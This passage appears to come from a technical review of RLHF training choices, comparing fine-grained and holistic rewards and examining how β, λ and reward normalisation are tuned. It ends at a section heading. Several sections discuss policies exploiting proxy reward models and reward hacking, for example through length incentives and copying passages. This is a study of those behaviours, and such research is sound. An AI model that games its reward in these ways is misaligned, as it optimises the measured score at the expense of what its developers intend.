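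More exploration can also find more of those mistakes. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes three possible completions with true acceptabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The learned reward combines acceptability with an irrelevant feature and comes to 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the worst completion scores highest. If we treat each completion as a single choice and give them invented probabilities of 50, 48 and 2 per cent, a group of eight samples contains the worst completion 15 per cent of the time, by the same formula that gives the chance of finding a rare correct answer. At a temperature of 1.5, the worst completion's probability rises to 5.6 per cent, and the chance that the group contains it rises to 37 per cent. Whenever it appears beside the others, GRPO gives it the largest advantage.

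Overestimating uncertain rewards makes sense when new human comparisons will correct the reward model. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* describes methods that do this deliberately, so that the policy tries unfamiliar responses and people can compare them. If the reward model will stay fixed, pessimism makes more sense, and *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) recommends training the reward model to underrate what the policy might exploit. In simulations with a gold reward model, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that repeated retraining reduced over-optimisation but never eliminated it, and the improvement levelled off after about three rounds.

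## Preference feedback and fine-grained feedback compared

A holistic reward gives one score to a whole response, while fine-grained rewards score its parts. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained policies with PPO on both kinds of reward and searched the same grid of settings for each. The best KL coefficient β and the best λ differed between the two, but several factors besides the kind of reward could explain this.

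### Two tasks and their rewards

The reward in this work can be fine-grained in two ways. It can arrive more often, for instance after every sentence, and it can come from several reward models that each look for one kind of error. Each token receives

$$
r_t=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{L_k}\mathbf{1}(t=T_j^k)\,w_k\,R_k(x,y,j)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}
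$$

The formula uses *K* reward models. Model *k* has weight *w*ₖ and divides the response into *L*ₖ segments. It assigns its score for segment *j* to that segment's last token, *T*ⱼᵏ. With one model and one segment, the formula reduces to the classic reward, so the rest of PPO needs no change.

In the detoxification task, GPT-2 large writes continuations of up to 48 tokens for web text that tends to provoke toxic language. Both rewards are computed from the scores of Perspective, a widely used classifier that rates the toxicity of text from 0 (harmless) to 1 (toxic). The holistic reward is 1 minus the toxicity of the whole continuation. The sentence-level reward is the toxicity of the text before the sentence minus the toxicity after it, so a sentence that makes the text more toxic gets a negative reward.

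In the question-answering task, a T5-large model reads passages and writes a long answer to an ambiguous question. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples, then paid annotators to mark errors in its answers to about 2,800 further questions. They trained three reward models on these marks. The first gives +1 or −1 to each sub-sentence (text between commas or semicolons), depending on whether it is relevant and free of repetition. The second similarly scores each sentence for factual accuracy, and the third scores the completeness of the whole answer. The three rewards have weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3, respectively. For the holistic baseline, the same annotators compared pairs of answers, and Wu and colleagues trained a preference reward model on 14,981 of these comparisons.

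The detoxification comparison isolates the timing of the reward, because the same classifier supplies both the holistic and the fine-grained reward. In question answering, the two kinds of reward also carry different information. The preference model agreed with people on only 57.2 per cent of pairs, against 70.9 per cent for the completeness model. The relevance and factuality models labelled 69.6 and 77.8 per cent of segments correctly. Any advantage of fine-grained feedback on this task may therefore come from more accurate reward models rather than more frequent rewards.

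### What the two rewards achieved

The detoxification results are averages over three runs. Toxicity is the highest score among four continuations of each prompt, averaged over prompts. Perplexity measures how poorly a larger GPT-2 model predicts the text, and lower values indicate more fluent writing.

| Model | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before RL | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| Holistic reward | 0.130 | 11.75 |
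| Sentence-level reward | 0.081 | 9.77 |

The sentence-level reward cut toxicity by 58 per cent with little effect on fluency, while the holistic reward cut it by 32 per cent and made the text noticeably less fluent. Toxicity also fell faster during training with the sentence-level reward, although scoring each response required several calls to the classifier. Perspective supplied both the reward and the test scores, so the toxicity results measure how well each policy optimised its proxy reward. Perplexity provides a partial check on whether the policies exploited the classifier.

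The table gives automatic scores for question answering on 948 test questions, again averaged over three runs. ROUGE measures overlap with human-written answers.

| Model | Sub-sentences judged relevant | Sentences judged factual | Completeness score | ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 51.3% | 74.9% | −0.053 | 48.96 |
| Preference reward | 48.2% | 78.1% | 0.101 | 49.84 |
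| Fine-grained rewards | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 | 49.93 |

The first three scores come from the same reward models that trained the fine-grained policy, so they favour it. The two RL policies have nearly equal ROUGE scores. Human judgements are better evidence. On 200 test questions, judges found the fine-grained policy's answer more complete than the preference policy's in 39 cases (19.5 per cent) and less complete in 19 (9.5 per cent), a gap that chance would seldom produce. They rated its overall quality better in 61 cases (30.5 per cent) and worse in 49 (24.5 per cent), a gap that chance could easily produce. They also found fewer irrelevant passages and factual errors in the fine-grained policy's answers.

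### The grid and the chosen settings

For each reward on each task, Wu and colleagues searched learning rates of 5 × 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ and 2 × 10⁻⁵, KL coefficients of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, λ values of 0.95, 0.97 and 0.99, and 2, 4 or 8 samples per prompt. A full grid has 81 combinations. They chose these settings:

| Task | Reward | β | λ | Learning rate | Samples per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxification | Holistic | 0.3 | 0.99 | 10⁻⁵ | 4 |
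| Detoxification | Sentence-level | 0.1 | 0.95 | 10⁻⁵ | 4 |
| Question answering | Preference | 0.2 | 0.99 | 10⁻⁵ | 4 |
| Question answering | Fine-grained | 0.3 | 0.95 | 10⁻⁵ | 4 |

Moving from holistic to fine-grained rewards lowered the chosen β in detoxification and raised it in question answering, so these results support no general rule about β. The λ values are more consistent, at 0.99 for both holistic rewards and 0.95 for both fine-grained ones. If each λ had been chosen at random, this exact pattern would have had a 1 in 81 chance of occurring. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because anyone looking for patterns in the table would also have noticed several others.

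The paper omits the results for the rejected settings, so λ = 0.97 may have done almost as well as either extreme. Seven of the eight chosen values of β and λ lie at an end of the range tested, so the true optimum may lie outside it in each of these cases. For instance, the sentence-level reward might have worked better at β = 0.05. The lowest β in the grid, 0.1, is at least five times the best value in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*.

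The selected learning rate and number of samples were in the middle of their ranges in all four cases. This suggests that neither depends strongly on the kind of reward, although a modest difference would not show up because the tested values were a factor of two apart.

### Which discount the search varied

Wu and colleagues call λ "the discounting factor for rewards", which would normally describe γ. Their advantage formula is standard GAE, with both γ and λ, and their algorithm lists the two as separate inputs. They therefore probably varied GAE λ under a misleading name and left γ fixed. γ may have been 1, the usual value, but the paper never states it. The training code would settle the question. It was released in July 2023, according to the project page for *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*.

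The choice of reading matters because lowering γ would have changed the objective. At γ = 0.95, the first token's return includes only 0.6 per cent of a completeness score given 99 tokens later. Training would then have done little to favour openings that help completeness. Completeness still improved, which fits the GAE reading slightly better, though the reward would have affected tokens near the end of the answer under either reading.

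If λ is the GAE parameter, searching over it changed only the policy's advantages. The printed formula for the critic's targets contains γ but no λ, so the critic learned from the same kind of target throughout. Yuan and colleagues later recommended a similar separation between advantages and critic targets for long responses.

### Detoxification: equal totals but unequal β

A difference in reward scale cannot explain why the holistic reward ended with three times the β of the sentence-level reward. Let *P* be the toxicity score of the text so far. When the sentence rewards are added up, every intermediate score cancels:

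$$
\sum_{j=1}^{L}\left[P(y_1,\dots,y_{j-1})-P(y_1,\dots,y_j)\right]=P(\varnothing)-P(y)
$$

Here *P*(∅) is the score before the first sentence. Suppose it is 0, and that toxicity rises to 0.1 after the first sentence and 0.4 after the second. The sentence rewards are −0.1 and −0.3, which add up to −0.4, while the holistic reward is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The two totals differ by 1 whatever the policy writes. At γ = 1 this constant does not affect the optimal policy, so both rewards have the same optimum at the same β.

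Wu and colleagues found that a higher β lowered perplexity but raised toxicity, so no single value was best on both measures. They therefore picked settings that gave similar perplexity under the two rewards. This is a reasonable way to compare two methods, but it means they chose each β to reach a certain fluency rather than to get the best result from each reward. The match was also loose, with test perplexities of 11.75 and 9.77.

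On this view, the policy with the holistic reward needed a stronger penalty to stay fluent and still ended up less fluent. One plausible reason is noisy credit assignment. If a continuation contains one insult, a single late score makes every token in it less likely, including the harmless ones. Changes to harmless tokens move the policy away from the reference model without reducing toxicity, and a higher β limits them. Sentence-level scores direct more of the change at the sentence with the insult. λ also differed between the two runs, so we cannot tell from the chosen settings how much of the effect is due to each difference.

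Plotting toxicity against perplexity for every run in the grid would have given a more informative comparison, without having to pick one β for each reward. It would have shown whether the sentence-level reward is better at every level of fluency.

### Question answering: how summed rewards change the scale

In question answering, the segment rewards do not cancel. An answer of three sentences, each with two sub-sentences, can earn 6 × 0.3 = 1.8 for relevance and 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 for factuality, a total of 3.3 before the completeness score. An error-free answer twice as long earns 6.6, even if the second half adds little that the reader wanted.

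The KL penalty grows with answer length, as do summed fine-grained rewards, but a holistic score does not. With summed rewards, a given β may therefore balance reward and penalty more consistently across short and long answers, but the policy also gains a direct incentive to choose its length according to the reward for one more sentence.

If the relevance model rejects both sub-sentences of an extra sentence of correct background information, the sentence earns 0.5 for factuality and loses 2*w*₁ for relevance, where *w*₁ is the relevance weight. The table compares this net reward with Wu and colleagues' results at three values of *w*₁, with the other weights fixed.

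| Relevance weight *w*₁ | Reward for the extra sentence | Average length | Judged relevant | Judged factual | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.3 | 74.92 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.231 |
| 0.3 | −0.1 | 98.66 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 |
| 0.2 | +0.1 | 109.63 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.241 |

Answers grew longer as the reward for the extra sentence increased. When Wu and colleagues removed the relevance model, such a sentence would have received the full 0.5. The average length on the development set then reached 179 tokens, close to the limit of 200, and the policy copied large amounts of text from the passages. Removing the factuality model instead shortened answers to an average of 78 tokens. The policy then tended to answer directly without using the passages, which led to many invented facts.

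The paper shows a sweep only for these weights. Changing *w*₁ by 0.1 moved the factuality score by 4 to 6 points, more than the 3.5-point gap between the fine-grained and preference policies. Wu and colleagues searched *w*₁ and the completeness weight between 0 and 0.5 and chose values that let all three rewards rise during training. The preference reward had no such weights to adjust, so the fine-grained policy benefited from an extra round of tuning.

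The zero point of segment scores also matters because, unlike a constant added to a holistic score, a constant *c* added to every segment score can change the optimal policy by raising the total by *c* for each segment. If the relevance model gave 2 and 0 instead of +1 and −1, the gap between good and bad sub-sentences would be the same, but bad ones would no longer reduce the total. In the example above, the extra sentence would then add 0.5 at any relevance weight. *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024) extends the same scheme to three levels, with rewards at the end of the response, the end of each sentence and the closing bracket of each citation. It adds together rewards that fall on the same token. The total therefore depends on the number of citations as well as their quality, and setting the zero point so that scores are too high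 could encourage unnecessary citations.

### Comparing the two β values in question answering

The chosen β was 0.3 for the fine-grained rewards and 0.2 for the preference reward. The strength of the penalty also depends on the spread of the scores, so the higher β did not necessarily constrain the fine-grained policy more. A single factual error changes the fine-grained total by 1.0, so at β = 0.3 the optimal policy favours the correct answer over an otherwise equal answer containing the error by a factor of exp(1/0.3), or about 28.

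The corresponding factor for the preference reward is uncertain because it depends on how the reward model's scores were scaled, so the two β values alone do not show which policy was more tightly constrained. If training used the raw scores and they were well calibrated, an accuracy of 57.2 per cent would mean that two answers typically differed by about 0.29. At β = 0.2 this gives a factor of 4, which would make the preference policy the more tightly constrained. If the training code instead rescaled the scores to a standard deviation of 1, two answers would typically differ by about 1.1, giving a factor of about 280, and the preference policy would be much more loosely constrained.

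Experience with holistic rewards suggests that reward scale is not always so critical. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* did not normalise rewards and found PPO "quite robust" to the different output ranges of its reward models. It did lower β from 0.05 to 0.0325 for reward models of 70 billion parameters, because a weaker penalty improved training with these models but not with smaller ones. A likely reason is that a policy can safely move further when its reward model is more accurate. In question answering, however, the fine-grained policy had the higher β despite its more accurate reward models, possibly because its summed rewards were larger in scale.

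### Why nearby rewards may favour a lower λ

Wu and colleagues do not explain why fine-grained rewards did best with a lower λ. The following explanation is a hypothesis that their experiments do not test.

When a token affects only its own sentence, the scores of later sentences add noise to the estimate of that token's effect. A lower λ reduces the weight of those later scores while keeping more of the nearby score. A single reward at the end of the response provides no such nearby score.

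Suppose a response has four sentences of 25 tokens each, and the sentence scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. γ is 1, there is no KL penalty, and the critic knows only the average score still to come. A good opening token is a local choice if it raises the score of the first sentence alone by 1, and a global choice if it raises the scores of all four sentences by 1 each. The table gives the average increase in the token's advantage divided by the standard deviation of the noise, so a higher number means a clearer learning signal.

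| λ | Sentence rewards, local choice | Sentence rewards, global choice | One final reward, local choice | One final reward, global choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 0.99 | 0.68 | 1.93 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 0.97 | 0.89 | 1.58 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 0.95 | 0.96 | 1.32 | 0.50 | 2.00 |

With sentence rewards, lowering λ to 0.95 nearly doubles the signal-to-noise ratio for a local choice but weakens the signal for a global choice by about a third. With one final reward, λ shrinks the signal and the noise equally, so the ratio stays the same. The opening token's advantage still becomes tiny compared with later tokens' advantages, because it directly receives only 0.6 per cent of the final score at λ = 0.95, against 37 per cent at 0.99. This would explain why 0.99 suited the holistic rewards and 0.95 the fine-grained ones.

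The explanation fits relevance and factual accuracy better than completeness. An irrelevant clause is mostly a local fault, but an answer may be incomplete because it followed one interpretation of an ambiguous question from the first sentence. The completeness score arrives only at the end, so at λ = 0.95 its effect on the opening tokens has to come through the critic. During training, the completeness reward fell at first and recovered later. Wu and colleagues attribute this to competition with the relevance reward, which rose quickly in the first 250 steps and then declined. A critic that learned to predict completeness slowly could also have contributed.

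The same reasoning applies to detoxification, but over shorter distances. The reward at the end of a 48-token continuation reaches the first token with a direct weight of 0.62 at λ = 0.99 and 0.09 at λ = 0.95. If the continuation has two sentences of equal length, the first sentence's reward reaches that token with a weight of 0.31 at λ = 0.95. A low λ therefore discards less information under the sentence-level reward, but a reasonable critic could make up for much of the loss under either reward because the distances are short.

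A direct test would give the same scores either at the end of each segment or all together at the end of the response, and sweep λ in both cases at several values of β. The test needs the total reward to be the same in both cases, which is already true for detoxification.

### Segment-level and token-level rewards

A reward model can learn fine-grained rewards from preferences between whole responses, without people marking individual errors. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains such a model. It scores every segment of a response, averages the scores, and learns to give the preferred response the higher average. A new segment begins wherever the SFT model's next-token entropy exceeds 1.75, on the assumption that the start of a new phrase is harder to predict than its continuation.

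They compared rewards at four levels of detail, using PPO with β = 0.01. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 and uncorrected win rates on Arena-Hard.

| Reward | Phi3-mini: AlpacaEval | Phi3-mini: Arena-Hard | Phi3.1-mini: AlpacaEval | Llama-3-8B: AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 18.89% | 25.1% | 14.93% | 16.31% |
| Whole response | 27.05% | 31.3% | 19.39% | 21.20% |
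| Sentence | 25.56% | 32.8% | not tested | not tested |
| Segment | 31.05% | 34.0% | 26.19% | 25.11% |
| Token | 27.82% | 27.2% | 22.48% | 23.84% |

Segment rewards did best throughout, but finer-grained rewards did not always help. For Phi3-mini, token rewards did worse than a holistic reward on Arena-Hard, and sentence rewards did slightly worse on AlpacaEval. Yin and colleagues argue that single tokens often mean too little to score. Their token-level reward model gave high scores to parts of words and repeated sentences, while the segment-level model gave the repeated sentences low scores. Lowering the entropy cutoff to 1.5, which shortens the segments, also weakened the policy.

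Yin and colleagues kept most settings at the defaults of the OpenRLHF training library, including an actor learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and a critic rate of 9 × 10⁻⁶. They considered the baselines tuned enough for a fair comparison, but they report no sweep of β, γ or λ. If the best λ depends on how often rewards arrive, a shared value favours some rows of the table over others.

They did vary the normalisation of the rewards, and it mattered more than the level of detail. Segment scores tend to differ between the beginning and the end of a response, so a single mean and standard deviation cannot fit both. Their normaliser estimates the two from the segment's relative position *p*, which runs from just above 0 to 1:

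$$
\mathrm{Mean}(p)=w_\mu\log p+b_\mu,\qquad \mathrm{Std}(p)=w_\sigma\log p+b_\sigma
$$

Simple linear regression on a calibration dataset gives the four constants. The program then subtracts the mean from each segment's score and divides by the standard deviation.

| Normalisation of segment rewards | AlpacaEval, length-corrected | Arena-Hard | Response length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.64% | 29.9% | 2,446 |
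| One mean and deviation for all segments | 17.34% | 31.3% | 2,420 |
| Mean and deviation of final segments only | 20.30% | 29.2% | 2,551 |
| Adjusted for position | 31.05% | 34.0% | 2,257 |

Segment rewards scored 7 to 10 points below the holistic reward on AlpacaEval with any of the three simpler normalisers, but 4 points above it with the position-adjusted one. Part of the difference may come from the KL penalty, because the normalisers scale the rewards differently while β stayed at 0.01 in every run. A separate sweep of β for each normaliser would show how much of the gain comes from adjusting for position. The choice of mean also changes the incentive to write more, as the zero point does in Wu and colleagues' scheme.

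When a holistic reward model was used to score unfinished text, the AlpacaEval win rate fell to 14.39 per cent, below the starting model's, and the average response shrank from 1,473 characters before RL to 691. The likely cause is that reward models tend to give unfinished responses low scores. If most intermediate scores are negative, adding segments tends to lower the total, and the policy gets a higher total reward by stopping early. The reverse combination, in which the segment-level model's average score is given only at the end of the response, reached a win rate of 27.15 per cent, about the same as an ordinary holistic reward.

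The method of assigning a segment's reward to its tokens also had a large effect. Yin and colleagues usually split the reward evenly, so each token in a ten-token segment gets a tenth. They also tried two alternatives, giving the full reward to only the last token or to every token.

| Distribution within the segment | AlpacaEval, length-corrected | Arena-Hard | Response length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
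| All on the last token | 25.98% | 39.1% | 2,666 |
| Repeated at every token | 26.34% | 23.0% | 1,795 |
| Split evenly | 31.05% | 34.0% | 2,257 |

Repeating the reward multiplies a ten-token segment's contribution by ten, equivalent to lowering β from 0.01 to 0.001 for that segment. It also gives long segments more influence than short ones. Yin and colleagues found that long responses often contained a few very negative segment scores. They think repetition amplified these scores until the policy's responses became too short.

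The other two methods give every response the same total reward. At γ = 1 they have the same objective and the same optimal policy at a given β, yet response lengths differed by 18 per cent and each method scored higher on one of the benchmarks. These differences must come from the training process. An even split gives out most of a segment's reward before the segment is complete, although the score depends on all its tokens. The last of ten tokens therefore receives credit for only a tenth of a reward that it helped to determine. If λ is below 1, earlier tokens also receive more of the reward directly than they would if it all came at the end. PPO's gradient estimate is then no longer correct on average for the shared objective, so a β or λ tuned with one method may not suit the other.

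## How settings are tuned and how robust results are

Two training methods with the same objective can need different values of β or λ, so a comparison between them depends partly on how researchers chose those values.

### Defaults, searches and target ranges

Many runs start from someone else's settings. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* copied most of its settings from TRL, an open training library, including a β of 0.05, a λ of 0.95 and a learning rate of 1.41 × 10⁻⁵. Copying avoids a hyperparameter search, but defaults vary widely. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained its PPO policies at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, 28 times lower. Its models were about seven times larger, and a default may not suit a new model size.

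Another approach is to adjust β until the policy is an acceptable distance from the reference model. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 models at OpenAI to summarise novels in stages. They took most hyperparameters from OpenAI's earlier work on summarisation but set β ad hoc, aiming for a KL divergence that seemed reasonable. This suited a project that repeatedly retrained its reward model, because the effect of a fixed β would have changed whenever the spread of reward scores did.

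Searches are more systematic but take many training runs. With four settings and three values of each, changing one setting at a time takes nine runs and a full grid takes 81, as in the search behind the fine-grained reward results. Changing one setting at a time misses interactions, such as the one between β and the learning rate. Even a full grid can miss the best values when they lie in a narrow range, as happens with λ on long responses.

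Researchers can also reduce the computation needed for tuning by tuning on one task and reusing the settings on others. In *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) tuned a PPO baseline over 16 combinations on one task and used the chosen settings on all 12. The tasks ranged from sorting words to logical deduction, and a script rewarded correct answers. Their own method, which rewrites an instruction to fit the answer the model gave and then trains on the pair, beat PPO by 11.2 per cent on average. PPO may have lost by that much partly because its settings suited only the first task. This is more likely because, as the researchers note, PPO is sensitive to hyperparameters.

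### What each selection criterion favours

Every search needs a score for comparing settings, and the value of β it selects depends on which score is used. The figures below are invented, but they follow the usual pattern of over-optimisation.

| β | KL divergence (nats) | Proxy reward | Proxy reward minus β × KL | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
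| 0.01 | 40 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.4 |

Choosing β by proxy reward gives 0.01, the worst of the three values by gold reward. Subtracting the KL penalty from the proxy reward doesn't help. The KL divergence is never negative, so reducing β never lowers the objective for a given policy, or the best attainable value across policies. A search that chooses β by the training objective will therefore drift towards zero. The objective is a fair score for comparing learning rates or values of λ at a fixed β.

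The gold reward is highest at β = 0.05. Choosing β this way works as long as the gold model's errors differ from the proxy's, which is doubtful if both learned from the same comparisons. Human ratings avoid that problem, and OpenAI used them to choose β for InstructGPT, but they are expensive and noisy. With 200 comparisons, a win rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of 3.5 points, so ratings can rule out bad values of β but can't distinguish between good values that are close together. A language-model judge is cheaper, but if the same judge also provides the final results, the search favours settings that exploit its biases, such as giving longer answers higher scores.

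Reward at equal KL divergence is better suited to comparing methods than to choosing β. It favours methods that gain a lot of reward per nat of divergence. The comparison should use gold reward, since Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given divergence without improving the gold reward. Comparing methods this way also assumes that moving away from the reference model is bad in itself, so a method designed to let the policy move further safely would look worse than it is.

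Validation scores can also differ too little to show which setting is best. In *On-Policy Distillation Meets Off-Policy GRPO*, Prabhakar, Pan and Ankisettipalli (2026) trained a model that reorders search results and tried several weights on its KL term. Weights of 0.1 and 0.5 tied for the best validation score in that sweep, at 0.7625, and a weight of 2 scored 0.7618. On unfamiliar search tasks, the same three runs scored 0.7538, 0.7610 and 0.7732 respectively. Choosing by validation score would have picked one of the two runs that did worse on unfamiliar tasks, because of a 0.0007 difference.

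### EPPO against PPO at five values of β

Miao and colleagues provide one of the more useful tests of whether a ranking survives retuning, because they compared their method with PPO at five values of β. Their method, energy loss-aware PPO (EPPO), replaces the KL penalty with a penalty on a quantity inside the network. The last layer of a language model turns one list of numbers into another, and the "energy" of a list is the sum of its absolute values. The energy loss *E* is the input's energy minus the output's, averaged over the tokens of the response. EPPO trains on

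$$
\hat r(x,y) = r(x,y) - w\,\left|E_{\pi}(x)-E_{\mathrm{SFT}}(x)\right|
$$

where *w* is the weight on the penalty. Energy loss rose during ordinary PPO training, and it rose most on responses that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking.

The comparison used Llama3-8B, reward models trained on human preferences, and GPT-4 as judge. The last two columns count a tie as half a win.

| β for PPO | AlpacaFarm: EPPO wins / ties / losses | Summaries: EPPO wins / ties / losses | EPPO's score, AlpacaFarm | EPPO's score, summaries |
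|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 65 / 19 / 16% | 64 / 23 / 13% | 74.5% | 75.5% |
| 0.001 | 56 / 27 / 17% | 63 / 22 / 15% | 69.5% | 74.0% |
| 0.01 | 51 / 29 / 20% | 61 / 23 / 16% | 65.5% | 72.5% |
| 0.1 | 58 / 24 / 18% | 57 / 25 / 18% | 70.0% | 69.5% |
| 0.5 | 60 / 23 / 17% | 63 / 23 / 14% | 71.5% | 74.5% |

EPPO beat PPO at every KL penalty β tested, but the size of its lead depended on the β used for PPO. On AlpacaFarm, the lead would have been 9 points larger against PPO at β = 0.0001 than against well-tuned PPO. PPO's best β also differed by a factor of ten between the two tasks. The PPO figures in the paper's main comparison match PPO's results at the best β for each task, which is the fair choice.

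PPO did worse on both sides of its best value, so the optimum probably lies within the range tested. It may fall between two grid points, since neighbouring values differ by a factor of 5 or 10. But a finer grid is unlikely to let PPO match EPPO, because PPO trails by 15.5 points on AlpacaFarm and moving from one value to the next changed EPPO's score by at most 5 points.

PPO might have done better with a different learning rate. Miao and colleagues kept the policy's rate at 5 × 10⁻⁷ and λ at 0.95 throughout, so they never tested PPO with both a weaker penalty and a lower learning rate. Their penalty sweep also covers only one of their four models. On Mistral-7B, EPPO beat penalised PPO by only 36 per cent to 34, with 30 per cent ties, on prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. Retuning either method could easily reverse that result.

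Human annotators and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with GPT-4 that EPPO was better than penalised PPO on Llama3-8B. The annotators preferred EPPO on AlpacaFarm by 49 per cent to 19, and Claude preferred it by 50 to 23. EPPO's search was slightly larger, with eight values of *w* against five of β for penalised PPO, but this matters little given such large margins.

### Q-learning against PPO

The evidence for *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* is weaker, although it too covers a range of β. Its algorithm, KLQ, trains one function that predicts the value of choosing token *a* in state *s*:

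$$
Q(s,a) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)} + V(s)
$$

This is the optimal-policy formula solved for the value of a token. KLQ minimises the squared error between *Q* and the observed outcomes, and because the policy is part of *Q*, this also changes the policy. KLQ has no clipping or separate policy loss. The paper proves that these updates match those of a modified PPO, so large differences between the two algorithms would be surprising.

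The researchers trained 1-billion-parameter models on summarization and dialogue with learned reward models. When they varied β and plotted reward against KL divergence, the results for the two algorithms looked much the same. Reward did not rise steadily with divergence, which the paper attributes to noise between runs.

GPT-4o mini, as judge, preferred KLQ at every β on both tasks. The test used only 32 prompts per task, each judged twice with the order of the answers swapped. At a win rate of 60 per cent, 64 independent judgements would give a 95 per cent interval of about 48 to 72 per cent, which includes 50 per cent, a draw. Two judgements of the same pair are not independent, so the true interval is wider. The paper plots 80 per cent intervals, which are narrower than the usual 95 per cent ones. Winning at every β is weaker evidence than it seems because each comparison used the same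 32 prompts, and a set that happened to suit KLQ would favour it each time.

KLQ may have done better with other settings, since it used ones that TRL's developers had tuned for PPO. In a separate sweep, the default learning rate worked well for both algorithms, and KLQ seemed slightly less sensitive to changes in learning rate. For KLQ, λ = 0.95 was close to the best value. KLQ performs about as well as PPO at PPO's settings, but a larger test is needed to confirm the judge's preference.

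### A case where settings barely matter

Prabhakar and colleagues train a 1-billion-parameter search model with a form of GRPO. For each query, the model samples several rankings of the candidate documents. A fixed teacher model rates the documents, and a ranking earns more reward when it places highly rated documents nearer the top. The reward is therefore learned, although it comes from a teacher and not directly from human preferences. The KL term pulls the model towards the teacher instead of a reference model, so its weight is not comparable with β in RLHF.

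Each sweep varied one setting around the default. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the table gives the range of scores for each sweep, including the default run.

| Setting | Values | Validation score | Score on unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples per query | 4 to 12 | 0.7607–0.7630 | 0.7669–0.7694 |
| Temperature | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.7611–0.7625 | 0.7649–0.7673 |
| KL weight | 0.1 to 2 | 0.7618–0.7625 | 0.7538–0.7732 |
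| Entropy bonus | 0 to 0.1 | 0.7613–0.7624 | 0.7665–0.7689 |

The validation scores hardly change, likely because the task leaves little room for exploration to matter. Half of the queries have three candidate documents or fewer, and so at most six possible orders, many of which a group of four samples already covers. A language model writing 500 tokens has far more possible responses, so this stability probably doesn't carry over to RLHF.

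Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that a stronger KL term helps on unfamiliar tasks, where changing the KL weight changed the scores by 0.019. Their run without the term casts doubt on this, because it scored 0.7688, higher than every weight except 2. The score therefore fell between weights of 0 and 0.1 and then rose. Either a real effect or variation between runs could produce this pattern, since most settings had only one training run.

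The new method's lead over a student that simply imitated the teacher's scores held across all the settings tested only on unfamiliar tasks, where every run in the sweep beat the imitating student's score of 0.7212. On validation, the default run led by only 0.0016, and the lead disappeared with four samples per query. The imitating student had no comparable sweep.

### A case where settings decide the outcome

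In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in a puzzle world with a verifiable reward. They trained small language models from scratch on games in which, for example, a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works. After two failures with the key, switching tools is the better choice. They then trained the models with GRPO, rewarding them for leaving the room in time.

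When the original games rarely showed the switch, each run tended to learn it for all nine test rules or for none. Of 210 runs, 138 learned it for none, 53 for all nine and only 19 for some. Runs with identical settings could learn it for all or for none. The outcome was predictable from the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt would switch and win, calculated from the model before RL. With ten expected groups, a run had about a 10% chance of learning the switch, compared with 50% for 35 groups and about 90% for 80.

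The number of samples per prompt strongly affects whether a run learns. With the same 102,400 attempts, nine of ten runs learned with groups of 4 samples, but only one of ten learned with groups of 256. Larger groups meant fewer groups, and a second success in the same group adds little to the first.

The researchers then tested twelve variations of the recipe, for a total of 910 runs including those with the original. The number of successful groups was a better predictor than simpler counts under all thirteen recipes, but the number needed changed. A lower learning rate or a simpler optimiser required two to three times as many groups, and a KL penalty about one and a half times as many. A run expected to produce 80 successful groups would therefore almost certainly learn under the original recipe, but would have only about even odds of learning at the lower learning rate. Someone who compared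 two algorithms, one at each rate, could easily mistake the effect of the learning rate for a difference between the algorithms.

A single formula fitted across recipes could predict results for a left-out recipe only if that recipe lay between others in the fit. It failed for lower learning rates and new model sizes, which were outside the tested range. The same caution applies to any sweep, since results at learning rates of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ can help predict results at 3 × 10⁻⁶ but are of little use at 10⁻⁷.

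Tuning with short trials could reject settings that would have worked in a full run. When Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues split one run's budget into eight fresh starts, at least one start succeeded in only three of ten cases, while the uninterrupted run succeeded in nine of ten. The experiments used tiny models in an artificial world, and outcomes may be less abrupt when rewards give partial credit, as RLHF rewards usually do.

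### Why error bars over seeds are too narrow

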